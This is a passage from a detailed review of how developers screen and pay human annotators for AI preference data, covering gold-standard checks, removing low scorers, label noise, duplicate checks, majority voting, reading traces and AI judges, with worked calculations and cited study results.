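Clear instructions made a much larger difference. Annotators with detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps were right 85.6% of the time, against 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without help. Part of this gap arose because a researcher had used the detailed rules to set the correct answers. Still, a company that marks people against rules it hasn't explained will also see lower scores, and explaining the rules may cost less than a bonus.

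Checking an AI model's statements is closer to preference work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some could double their hourly pay by matching at least 80% of the gold labels. On sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, average accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the average so far below 80%, many people may have thought the bonus was out of reach.

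The bonus seemed to help more on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. This result barely reached statistical significance, and Jain and colleagues made several such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that bonuses help most on hard items.

Evidence on linear pay is thinner. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions alone and with an AI model, ran one pilot with flat pay and another that added $0.10 per correct answer, up to $1.30. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. The paper calls the improvement small, and answering questions is a different job from judging someone else's answers.

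Before tying pay to gold scores, a company can run a small pilot on flat pay, as Ho and colleagues suggest, to see whether annotators who take longer are more accurate. For preference comparisons, the result will probably depend on whether mistakes come mostly from haste or from lack of skill.

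## Whether removing low scorers improves the trained model

Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest annotators and kept the good ones throughout the project. They also tried training the reward model without labels from annotators with lower agreement rates, but this did not help. Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. It was better to include even the labels that annotators gave with low confidence.

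Removing low scorers improves the trained model only if gold scores predict how well people judge ordinary comparisons, the removal makes the dataset more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of data. The finding by Stiennon and colleagues mainly concerns the loss of data. They give no numbers for it, so the harm from filtering may have been small.

### Fewer clean labels or more noisy ones

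A weak annotator's labels are still useful if the annotator is right more often than wrong. Suppose a dataset has 64,000 comparisons, about as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. A quarter come from weak annotators, who match the researchers' choices 65% of the time, and the rest come from stronger annotators, who match them 76% of the time. The average agreement is then 73%, the rate the team estimated for its training data. For simplicity, this example treats the researchers' choices as correct.

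The weak annotators supply 10,400 right labels and 5,600 wrong ones, a surplus of 4,800 right labels. Deleting their work cuts the whole dataset's surplus from 29,760 to 24,960. It also cuts the typical chance variation in that surplus from 224 labels to 187. In both cases the surplus is 133 times the chance variation, so the smaller, cleaner dataset is about as useful as the larger, noisier one.

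This ratio grows with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer can treat any change in it as a change in the number of labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The last column of the table uses that figure to estimate how deleting labels would change accuracy.

| Accuracy of the weakest quarter | Ratio with everyone included | Ratio without the weakest quarter | Estimated change in reward-model accuracy from deletion |
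|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 142 | 133 | −0.2 points |
| 65% | 133 | 133 | none |
| 60% | 124 | 133 | +0.2 points |
| 50% (guessing) | 107 | 133 | +0.7 points |

In the real project, annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Few of the annotators who remained after the dismissals can have been far below the break-even point, so it is not surprising that leaving out the weaker ones brought no gain.

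An annotator who matches 65% of gold answers when careful people match 76% has an effort rate of about 58%. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the work would still match 71%, and the developer should keep those labels. About 25 clear-cut gold comparisons are enough to tell half effort from full effort. Finer distinctions take a hundred or more, and they are useful for setting pay and assigning future work, but not for deciding which old labels to delete.

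Dismissing an annotator and deleting their labels are separate decisions. If the stronger annotators had judged the weak annotators' 16,000 comparisons instead, the dataset would have stayed the same size and the reward model would have gained about half a point. It therefore made sense for Stiennon and colleagues to dismiss annotators and still train on their labels. Giving the weak labels less weight would also be better than deleting them, but only by about 0.1 points in this example.

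The calculation assumes that mistakes are random and cancel out. If the weak annotators all favour longer answers, their mistakes will not cancel out, and the reward model will learn to favour length. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a related problem. Annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and reward models tend to memorise the resulting faulty patterns. Removing low scorers does not fix this, because good annotators also find these prompts hard.

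The choice of test labels could also explain the awkward result. If some test labels come from the weaker annotators, a reward model trained on their labels has an advantage because it has learned the patterns in them. Removing those annotators from the training data can then lower measured accuracy even if the reward model has become better at predicting what the researchers want.

### Gold scores and ordinary comparisons

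In the Prolific experiment, people who passed both gold comparisons were 11 points more accurate on other clear-cut pairs. Evidence about ordinary work is harder to find. The best historical case is the project by Ziegler and colleagues, because Scale had already filtered their annotators on hidden benchmark items. Two of the researchers later judged 100 ordinary queries from each of two tasks, story continuation and summarization. Each query had four options, and a researcher and an annotator picked the same one 44% of the time for story continuations and 38% for summaries.

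The corresponding figure from Stiennon and colleagues is 77%, but their annotators chose between two summaries, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement instead of 25%. If both judges perceive the same underlying quality, each with some random error, then 44% and 38% agreement on four options correspond roughly to 65% and 61% on two.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how the teams measured agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either judge was indifferent, and their 77% comes from pairs written by one supervised model. The earlier figures have margins of error of about five points. The later team had also trained its annotators on researchers' answers, given them regular feedback and no longer collected labels while the model was changing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from removing low scorers.

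Still, annotators who had passed a gold-standard check often disagreed with the researchers about ordinary work. One reason may be that the benchmark answers came from Scale's trusted annotators. On summaries, annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the check kept people who shared the trusted annotators' standard and that standard differed from the researchers'.

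In the InstructGPT project, the screened annotators agreed with one another less often than the unscreened ones did (72.6% vs. 77.3%). The gap is more than twice its margin of error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Apart from shared shortcuts, one possible reason is that the screening test partly measured sensitivity to harmful content, and people selected for this sensitivity might notice different problems in the same answer. The unscreened group produced none of the training data, so the project's results can't show whether a reward model trained on their labels would have been better or worse.

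### What removal does to the dataset

*How Much Spam Can You Take?* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, 2011) used a simulation to test how well gold questions protect a dataset. The simulated annotators rated documents' relevance to a search on a five-point scale, with at least five votes per document. Careful annotators were right 65% of the time on average. Of the spammers, 40% answered at random, 40% mostly repeated one or two labels, and 20% did some of the work properly. Gold questions made up 30% of the work, and the simulation rejected anyone who got fewer than half of them right.

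When half of the annotators were spammers, gold questions and a majority vote resisted spam less well than many people believed at the time. The gold questions let some spammers through and rejected some careful annotators who were unlucky. A combined method that looked for large errors and repeated patterns, and collected extra votes on disputed documents, was 9% more accurate.

The comparison put gold questions at a disadvantage. Vuurens and colleagues tested only one arrangement of them, with a lenient pass mark, and acknowledge that more gold questions would probably have improved accuracy. They also designed their own methods to catch the kinds of spammer they had put into the simulation. Replacing gold questions with any one of these methods raised accuracy by at most 2%, so much of the advantage came from combining several. Their methods also need several votes on each item, which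 most preference projects don't collect.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested filters on real people in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025). They looked for datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers and found only two that met their criteria. In one, 123 annotators judged harmful language, and the dataset's creators had marked 15% of them as spammers. In the other, 207 people from Mechanical Turk answered a survey about their working experiences, and 19% were spammers. The filters used no gold answers and scored people mainly by comparing their answers with everyone else's.

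On the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that kept everyone. On the harmful-language data, two of the three filters did slightly better than that rule when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average answers began to move away from those of the genuine annotators. Filters based on agreement tended to remove people with unusual opinions, while most spammers answered much like everyone else.

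The spammers who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers, not random ones. Gold comparisons can catch this if the responses being compared appear in random order. In a survey where most people choose the same option, however, a spammer who repeats that option could score well on agreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped also comes from a filter without gold answers. They used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of single prompts from 0 to 100 rather than comparing two model answers. The researchers measured how inconsistently each person rated similar prompts, counting a difference of 15 points or more as a contradiction, and then excluded the people with high inconsistency.

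The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because less consistent annotators judged more permissively. The rating scale could explain part of this link. Strict annotators who rate nearly every prompt close to 100 have little room to give contradictory scores, so they may look consistent for that reason alone. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues also present the 13 points as the shift that filtering produces, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

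Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered data, and they call the effect of such filtering on reward models an open empirical question.

### How much noise hurts the finished model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect a model trained to summarise Reddit posts or give helpful replies in conversation. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, added a chosen share of wrong labels to its choices, and trained a smaller language model on the result with direct preference optimisation. They then counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

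When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. This explains how developers can train useful models on noisy preferences. It also suggests that the same clean-up improves the model far more when the data are very noisy.

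Removing low scorers usually changes the noise rate only slightly. If 5% of a workforce guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, about 0.5% of all labels will be wrong as a result. In a dataset with less than 30% noise, correcting all of those labels would raise the win rate by less than half a point. If a fifth of the workforce guesses on everything, about 10% of all labels will be wrong, and removing those people could make a visible difference.

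Gao and colleagues also tested filtering by keeping only the pairs on which their large reward model clearly favoured one answer. When mistakes fell mainly on close pairs, a moderately strict filter improved the trained model, although it removed more than half of the data. A very strict filter made the model worse because too little data remained.

Filtering did not help when the wrong labels were spread at random, since clear-cut pairs then contained as many mistakes as close ones. Careless annotators make this kind of mistake. Gold comparisons could help because they identify those annotators, which a filter on pairs can't do. But Gao and colleagues spread the mistakes over the whole dataset instead of assigning them to particular annotators, so they did not test this.

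### Newer experiments on cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data, all of which targeted suspect pairs or poor prompts rather than poor annotators. They trained the language model Llama3-8B on cleaned and uncleaned versions of four datasets and used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' answers. The most reliable method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. A variant reversed the recorded choice instead of removing the pair.

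| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs gave a higher score than no cleaning on all four datasets, while reversing their choices lowered the score on three. When the researchers read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Reversing the choice can't repair such a pair, and removing the annotator wouldn't fix the prompt that caused the problem.

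These gains partly depend on how the researchers measured them. Removing pairs whose labels conflict with reward models' scores may train a language model to score well on reward models in general, including the one used for the final evaluation. The benefit also varied with the training algorithm. When Yeh and Li used a different one on HelpSteer2, the same filter lowered the score from 6.92 to 4.31. They concluded that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but another cleaning method they tested on UltraFeedback gave a lower score than no cleaning at every removal level from 10% to 40%.

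Other researchers have had better results from reversing choices. In *RLTHF* (2025), they trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets and reversed the choices it disagreed with, 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in the other. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals. But when Yeh and Li used a similar method on Anthropic-HH, the score fell from 6.00 to 5.25, so even the question of what to do with a suspect label is unsettled.

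*Users as Annotators* comes closest to testing whether removing people helps. It uses the same effort rate η to describe chatbot users, who each choose between answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answers more often, so an algorithm can estimate each user's effort from their choices and keep only the labels of attentive users. The researchers report that this filtering improved the trained model. But a user who picks the stronger model's answers 60% of the time could be fully attentive if the two models are close in quality, or attentive on only a fifth of the comparisons if the stronger model's answer is always better. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a few dozen comparisons that experts have judged.

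Giving annotators more help may improve the model as much as removing low scorers. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators judged similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also saw guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. The sets of comparisons differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the exact advantage is uncertain. In the worked example, deleting a quarter of the data gained 0.7 points only if the people who produced it had guessed on everything.

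A more accurate reward model usually leads to a better language model, but not always. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained language models with four reward models of similar size, whose accuracy on a mixed test set ranged from 46% to 78%. On that set, language models trained with more accurate reward models scored higher. On the helpfulness test, however, a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better language model than one with 80%. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4, which the researchers used to decide which answers were correct.

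None of these experiments removes annotators for low gold scores and then measures the finished model. A developer can run that test on its own data by training one reward model on all the labels, one without the low scorers' labels, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen labels. The third model shows how much of any change comes from using less data. Experts should supply the test labels, so that no model scores higher for having learned particular annotators' habits.

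The test has to be large to detect a small difference in accuracy. If two reward models choose different responses in 10% of the test comparisons, a significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 31,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. The developer should also train each version several times, because Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the reward model's random starting values affected the result.

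## When careful annotators disagree with the experts, and checks that need no expert answer

Removing annotators with low gold scores changes whose preferences a dataset contains, as well as how accurate it is. An annotator who disagrees with the gold answer about which of two sums is right has made a mistake. But when annotators judge which of two condolence messages is kinder, the gold answer reflects the taste of the people who chose it, and the gold score partly measures how far an annotator shares that taste. A company that removes people by that score narrows the range of preferences its model can learn from.

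Experts are not always the better judges. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a study in which medical experts and laypeople marked the medical relations stated in a text. The experts were more likely to mark a relation that the text did not state, because they already knew it was true. *CrowdWorkSheets* also observes that people who commission annotation often select annotators by quality metrics, with little attention to their background or experience.

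### A careful minority that fails the test

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives an example of a legitimate difference in preference. A user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 fully careful annotators, and 1,000 of them prefer the religious reply, while the experts who set the gold answers prefer the secular one. The company uses the test of 107 gold comparisons with a pass mark of 98, and ten of the comparisons depend on this preference. Every annotator matches 95% of the other 97 gold answers. On the ten disputed comparisons, the 1,000 match 5% of the gold answers and the other 9,000 match 95%.

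| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators before the test | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Average gold score | 95% | 87% |
| Estimated effort rate | 100% | 81% |
| Annotators who fail | about 380 | about 993 |

Annotators in the minority score almost the same as people who guess on a fifth of the comparisons, even though they read every one. A second test doesn't help them if the same experts set the answers. With even five disputed items, 54% of the minority would fail, the same share as with five wrong gold answers.

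The removals would cut the religious reply's share of choices in ordinary comparisons of this kind from 14% to 5%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the secular reply's lead grows from 1.8 points to 2.9. A reward model that gives each reply one score for all users would have favoured the secular reply anyway, so here the removals mainly erase the evidence that a sizeable group disagrees. They do more damage if the experts hold the minority view. If 60% of the annotators preferred the religious reply, the same test would cut its share from 59% to about 6%.

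### How often careful people disagree

The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. In every country, people's choices ranged widely between secular and traditional values, and between personal freedom and economic security. Three of the four were AI-generated answers that the researchers selected to bring out differences in values, so ordinary comparisons will probably divide people less.

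*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed the MultiPref dataset to see whether the choice of annotators matters in ordinary preference data. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those comparisons.

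Chance could explain that figure. If a fifth of all comparisons were toss-ups on which everyone picked at random, the crowd workers and the experts would reach unanimous but opposite verdicts on about 2.5% of the dataset, which is 9% of the 2,885. The result doesn't prove that the two groups hold different standards, but it does show that two experts can agree on a comparison that isn't clear-cut. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the full dataset.

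Jha also ranked the six AI models in MultiPref by each group's labels, and the two rankings were identical. Matching rankings offer little reassurance to someone training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, or setting gold answers one at a time.

In the example, nearly all of the 1,000 annotators would miss the same ten items, so a company can look for a dissenting minority by checking for shared misses before it removes anyone. But people who share a shortcut also miss the same items, so the company would still have to ask some of the annotators for their reasons.

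Keeping these annotators achieves little if the comparisons never offer them the answer they want. Community Alignment sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values instead raised the average to 60%.

### What a developer can reply

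A developer may want annotators to apply its own standard, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Conflicting preferences can also harm training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Clear annotation rules improved the models, although the paper acknowledges that some preferences remain ill-defined or not universal even with such rules.

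A developer that takes this position can no longer present its data as a record of what people prefer. In the example, reading the final 5% as the share of annotators' choices favouring the religious reply would be wrong by nearly a factor of three. The developer also has to state its standard in the instructions, or it will be dismissing people for failing to guess what it wants. If the instructions call for secular replies, a religious annotator can follow them, and disagreeing with the expert answer is again evidence of carelessness or misunderstanding.

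Another reply is to limit gold comparisons to facts and other clear-cut matters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) show why factual checks are worth having. They asked people on Prolific to mark errors in answers from several language models. Hidden instructions had made some answers assertive and others cautious. The researchers also marked 300 examples themselves. The annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers.

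These annotators do not seem to have been careless. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes replaced one of two answers with an answer to a different prompt, and the same kind of annotators rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their own markings were not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. Still, the finding suggests that gold comparisons could usefully pair a confident answer containing a definite error with a plainer, correct one, since an annotator's values shouldn't affect that choice.

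If the company in the example drops the ten disputed items, the majority and the minority pass at the same rate, but the company can no longer check how annotators handle prompts about grief. An annotator could read the factual comparisons carefully and answer the rest without reading them, and still get the same score. The company also has to decide which items are clear-cut, and experts with similar backgrounds may overlook a difference of values. It can ask careful people from several backgrounds to judge the candidate items and keep only those that every group agrees on, but this takes many more judgements than asking two or three experts.

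### Five checks without expert answers

Some checks don't require anyone to decide in advance which answer should win. Attention checks are the simplest. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sought a varied group of participants, so it used two attention checks, a minimum completion time and a later quality review. It removed about 25% of the people recruited and kept 1,095.

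Attention checks don't test judgement, however. The checks below use the annotators' behaviour on ordinary comparisons, or an AI model's opinion of them.

| Check | Main fault it catches | Main fault it misses | Can a careful minority pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | Random choices | A shortcut applied consistently | Yes |
| Agreement with other annotators | Random choices and individual quirks | A shortcut that most annotators share | Often not |
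| Dawid-Skene model | High individual error rates | A shortcut that most annotators share | Often not |
| Reading trace | Choosing without opening an answer | Bad judgement after careful reading | Yes |
| AI judge as reference | Random choices and errors the judge can see | Errors and biases the judge shares | Only if the judge shares their view |

### Duplicate checks

In a duplicate check, an annotator judges some comparisons twice, preferably days apart, and the developer counts how often the two choices match. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the chance of a match as:

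P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the effort rate, and δ measures how much a careful person wavers. A fully careful annotator contradicts their earlier choice with probability δ/2, so they always repeat it when δ is 0 and repeat it half the time when δ is 1. Someone who guesses on everything also repeats half of their choices by luck.

This has the same form as the formula for matching an expert, with 1 − δ in place of c̄, which measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. A duplicate is therefore at least as informative as an expert's answer when 1 − δ is at least c̄. The last column of the table shows how many duplicates a developer needs to distinguish full effort from four-fifths effort with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

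| δ | Match rate at full effort | Match rate at four-fifths effort | Duplicates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% | about 47 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% | about 330 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

With clear-cut gold comparisons, c̄ is about 0.9, so duplicates do better only if δ is below 0.1. On close comparisons, where the expert and careful annotators each choose the same answer 65% of the time, c̄ is only 0.09, so duplicates do better unless careful annotators choose almost at random. Duplicates are therefore a better substitute for expert review of ordinary work than for a well-chosen gold set.

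Liu, Wang and colleagues used two preference datasets to compare the error of a duplicate check with the lowest total error that any expert check could achieve when detecting annotators working at 80% or 90% effort. The duplicate check did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close.

However, the researchers simulated the repeated answers instead of asking annotators to judge anything twice. They chose values of δ and ran 10,000 trials for each setting. They took the estimated split of opinion on each comparison from real datasets, but they assumed how consistent careful people would be. In their main analysis of pay, they set δ at 0.02.

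The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that δ can be much higher. Its participants repeated 68% of their choices, which puts δ at 0.64 if they were all fully careful. This estimate is probably too high, because participants could call the repeat a tie, which counted as a mismatch. But even with only 75 comparisons, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 68% and 99%.

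The advantage of duplicates depends on why a comparison is close. Suppose 65% of careful annotators choose answer A. If those annotators would always choose A and the other 35% would always choose B, everyone is consistent and δ is 0. But if each annotator would choose A 65% of the time, a careful annotator repeats the same choice only 54.5% of the time. Then 1 − δ is 0.09, equal to c̄, and duplicates have no advantage.

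Real annotators probably lie somewhere between these cases. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who labelled how pairs of sentences were related and explained each label. A program correctly identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. These annotators therefore had stable habits, though the habits included writing style as well as judgement. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues describe one person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They picked this case from a group of inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is.

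A developer can estimate δ by asking people it trusts to judge the same comparisons twice. Without that estimate, it can't tell a careful person who wavers from a decisive one who sometimes guesses, because both produce the same match rate.

The main weakness of duplicate checks is that an annotator can pass them by following any consistent rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers among the common errors in preference data. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat all their earlier choices and appear more careful than people who read both answers. If the longer answer is better in only 60% of comparisons, 40% of their labels will be wrong despite a perfect score.

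Repeating a comparison with the answers in reverse order exposes an annotator who always clicks the first one, because every repeat will contradict the earlier choice. It doesn't detect a preference for longer answers, but a few gold comparisons in which the shorter answer is clearly better would.

### Agreement with other annotators

A developer can also give the same comparison to several people and look for those who often disagree with the rest. This is less informative than a good gold answer, because the other annotators make mistakes too. Two careful people who each choose the better answer 95% of the time will agree on only 90.5% of clear-cut comparisons.

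Combining several annotators' opinions can also improve the labels. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the team usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. A rough calculation supports that decision. If the researchers' choices are taken as correct, 60,000 judgements could produce either 60,000 labels at 72% accuracy or 20,000 at 77%. The surplus of right labels over wrong ones is 120 times its standard deviation in the larger dataset and 91 times in the smaller one. Majority votes are therefore more useful for test data and gold answers, where each label matters more.

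Majority voting can reduce a minority's influence on the data as much as dismissing its members. In the example of the 10,000 annotators, 14% of individual choices favour the religious reply before any removals. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each comparison and the company keeps the majority choice, the share falls to about 5%, the same as after the removals. With five annotators, it falls to about 2%.

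For this reason, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the method of combining valid but conflicting judgements decides which interpretations a model can still learn from. A dataset maker quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. It is nevertheless common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how researchers use people to evaluate long AI-generated texts and found that around 30% of papers describe how they resolved disagreements, with majority voting the most common method, at 38%.

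A developer can avoid some of this loss by storing every annotator's choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that the developer can then weight the groups to match the population it wants to represent, or train a reward model that predicts a range of preferences. Weighting works only if the group is still in the data, and no adjustment can recover the views of 1,000 people from the seven who passed the gold test.

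Agreement between annotators also fails as a check on their work when most of them make the same mistake. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet annotators in the same study tended to miss such errors. An annotator who checked every fact would often have disagreed with the others and looked unreliable.

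### Estimating reliability without gold answers

A plain majority vote counts everyone equally. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes an older alternative, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator has their own error rates, and it estimates both from the annotators' labels. For preference comparisons it works roughly as follows:

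1. Take the majority choice on each comparison as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates from how often they disagree with the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right on 79% of comparisons. In a simple version of the model, each person's vote has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is their accuracy. The weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best annotator outvotes the other two, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. In practice the model has to estimate these accuracies, which is hard with only three annotators or a few shared comparisons.

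The method needs annotators to judge some of the same comparisons. A shared pool of questions, like the one OpenAI's summarisation team used, would be enough to start with. *Users as Annotators* applies a similar step-by-step estimate to chatbot users, whose work doesn't overlap, by relying on how often each user prefers the stronger of two models. According to the paper, a platform can't use gold questions or duplicates in this setting because it doesn't control what users ask and can't require them to judge an answer twice.

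Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has one true label, even when people legitimately differ. It will therefore treat the annotators who prefer religious replies as error-prone and give their other judgements less weight too. Ivey and colleagues' simulation showed how far this can distort estimates of reliability.

The method can also settle on a popular shortcut. For example, three of five annotators might always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of comparisons, while the other two read carefully and are always right. The majority vote always goes to the longer answer, so the model rates the first three as perfect and the careful two as right only 60% of the time. Further rounds give the same ratings. A few gold comparisons, whose answers are known, would correct this by showing that the first three are wrong 40% of the time.

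### Reading traces

Another approach is to record what annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people on Prolific and had three of them judge each of 1,000 preference comparisons. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words they uncovered, for how long and in what order.

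In 54% of cases, people returned to the prompt or to one of the answers after reading something else. They went back to the answer they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read in this way more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indecision. The share of words that people uncovered did not differ detectably between the two groups, averaging 58% for those who agreed and 57% for those who disagreed.

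Traces of this kind can show that someone never opened one of the answers, without requiring any judgement about which answer is better. But skipping is not always careless. People skipped more of the answers they rejected, especially towards the end, and a reader may need only two sentences to recognise a bad answer. An annotator can also move the mouse slowly over the text without thinking about what it says.

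de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor work. Their own averages offer no support for a general rule against fast readers, because people who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. A difference of 7% is also too small to identify individuals. Since the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, it can't show whether any of these habits leads to better judgements. The method has a practical cost as well: some people in a pilot study complained that uncovering the text slowed them down.

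### AI judges as a reference

An AI model can judge every comparison an annotator judges, at little cost, and the developer can use the model's choices as it would an expert's. If the AI judge matches careful people 90% of the time, c̄ is 0.8, and it takes about 200 comparisons to tell full effort from four-fifths effort. If it matches them only 60% of the time, c̄ falls to 0.2 and the number rises to about 6,500. An annotator who judges 1,000 comparisons a week would need over six weeks to judge that many, but no expert would have to read any of them.

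The lower figure is realistic for some personal judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users compared two responses to questions they had asked in the past, and one of the responses used personal information about them. The researchers tested AI judges only on strong preferences. A language model that received the question, both responses and the personal information predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%, and always guessing the more common choice would have done about as well as either.

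Collecting more comparisons averages out an AI judge's random errors but not its biases. In that study, the AI evaluators were much more likely than the users to favour responses that used personal information. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes respond to superficial features, such as an answer's length or the year of a cited source. If the judge favours long answers, collecting more data will make the developer more confident that annotators who share this bias are the careful ones.

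Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. A company that validates its AI judge against crowd workers and then uses it to assess experts could mark the experts down for differing from the crowd.

The judges also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. A developer should run every comparison in both orders and ignore those where the judge's choice changes. The remaining comparisons are mostly easy for the judge, so the check has the same limits as a gold set chosen by a reward model.

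An annotator who secretly copies a chatbot's choices will do very well on this check, while one who notices an error the judge missed will lose a point. Using the judge to find comparisons for an expert to read is safer than dismissing annotators because they disagree with it. If the expert reads a random sample of the disagreements and often agrees with the annotator, the judge is unreliable on that kind of question.
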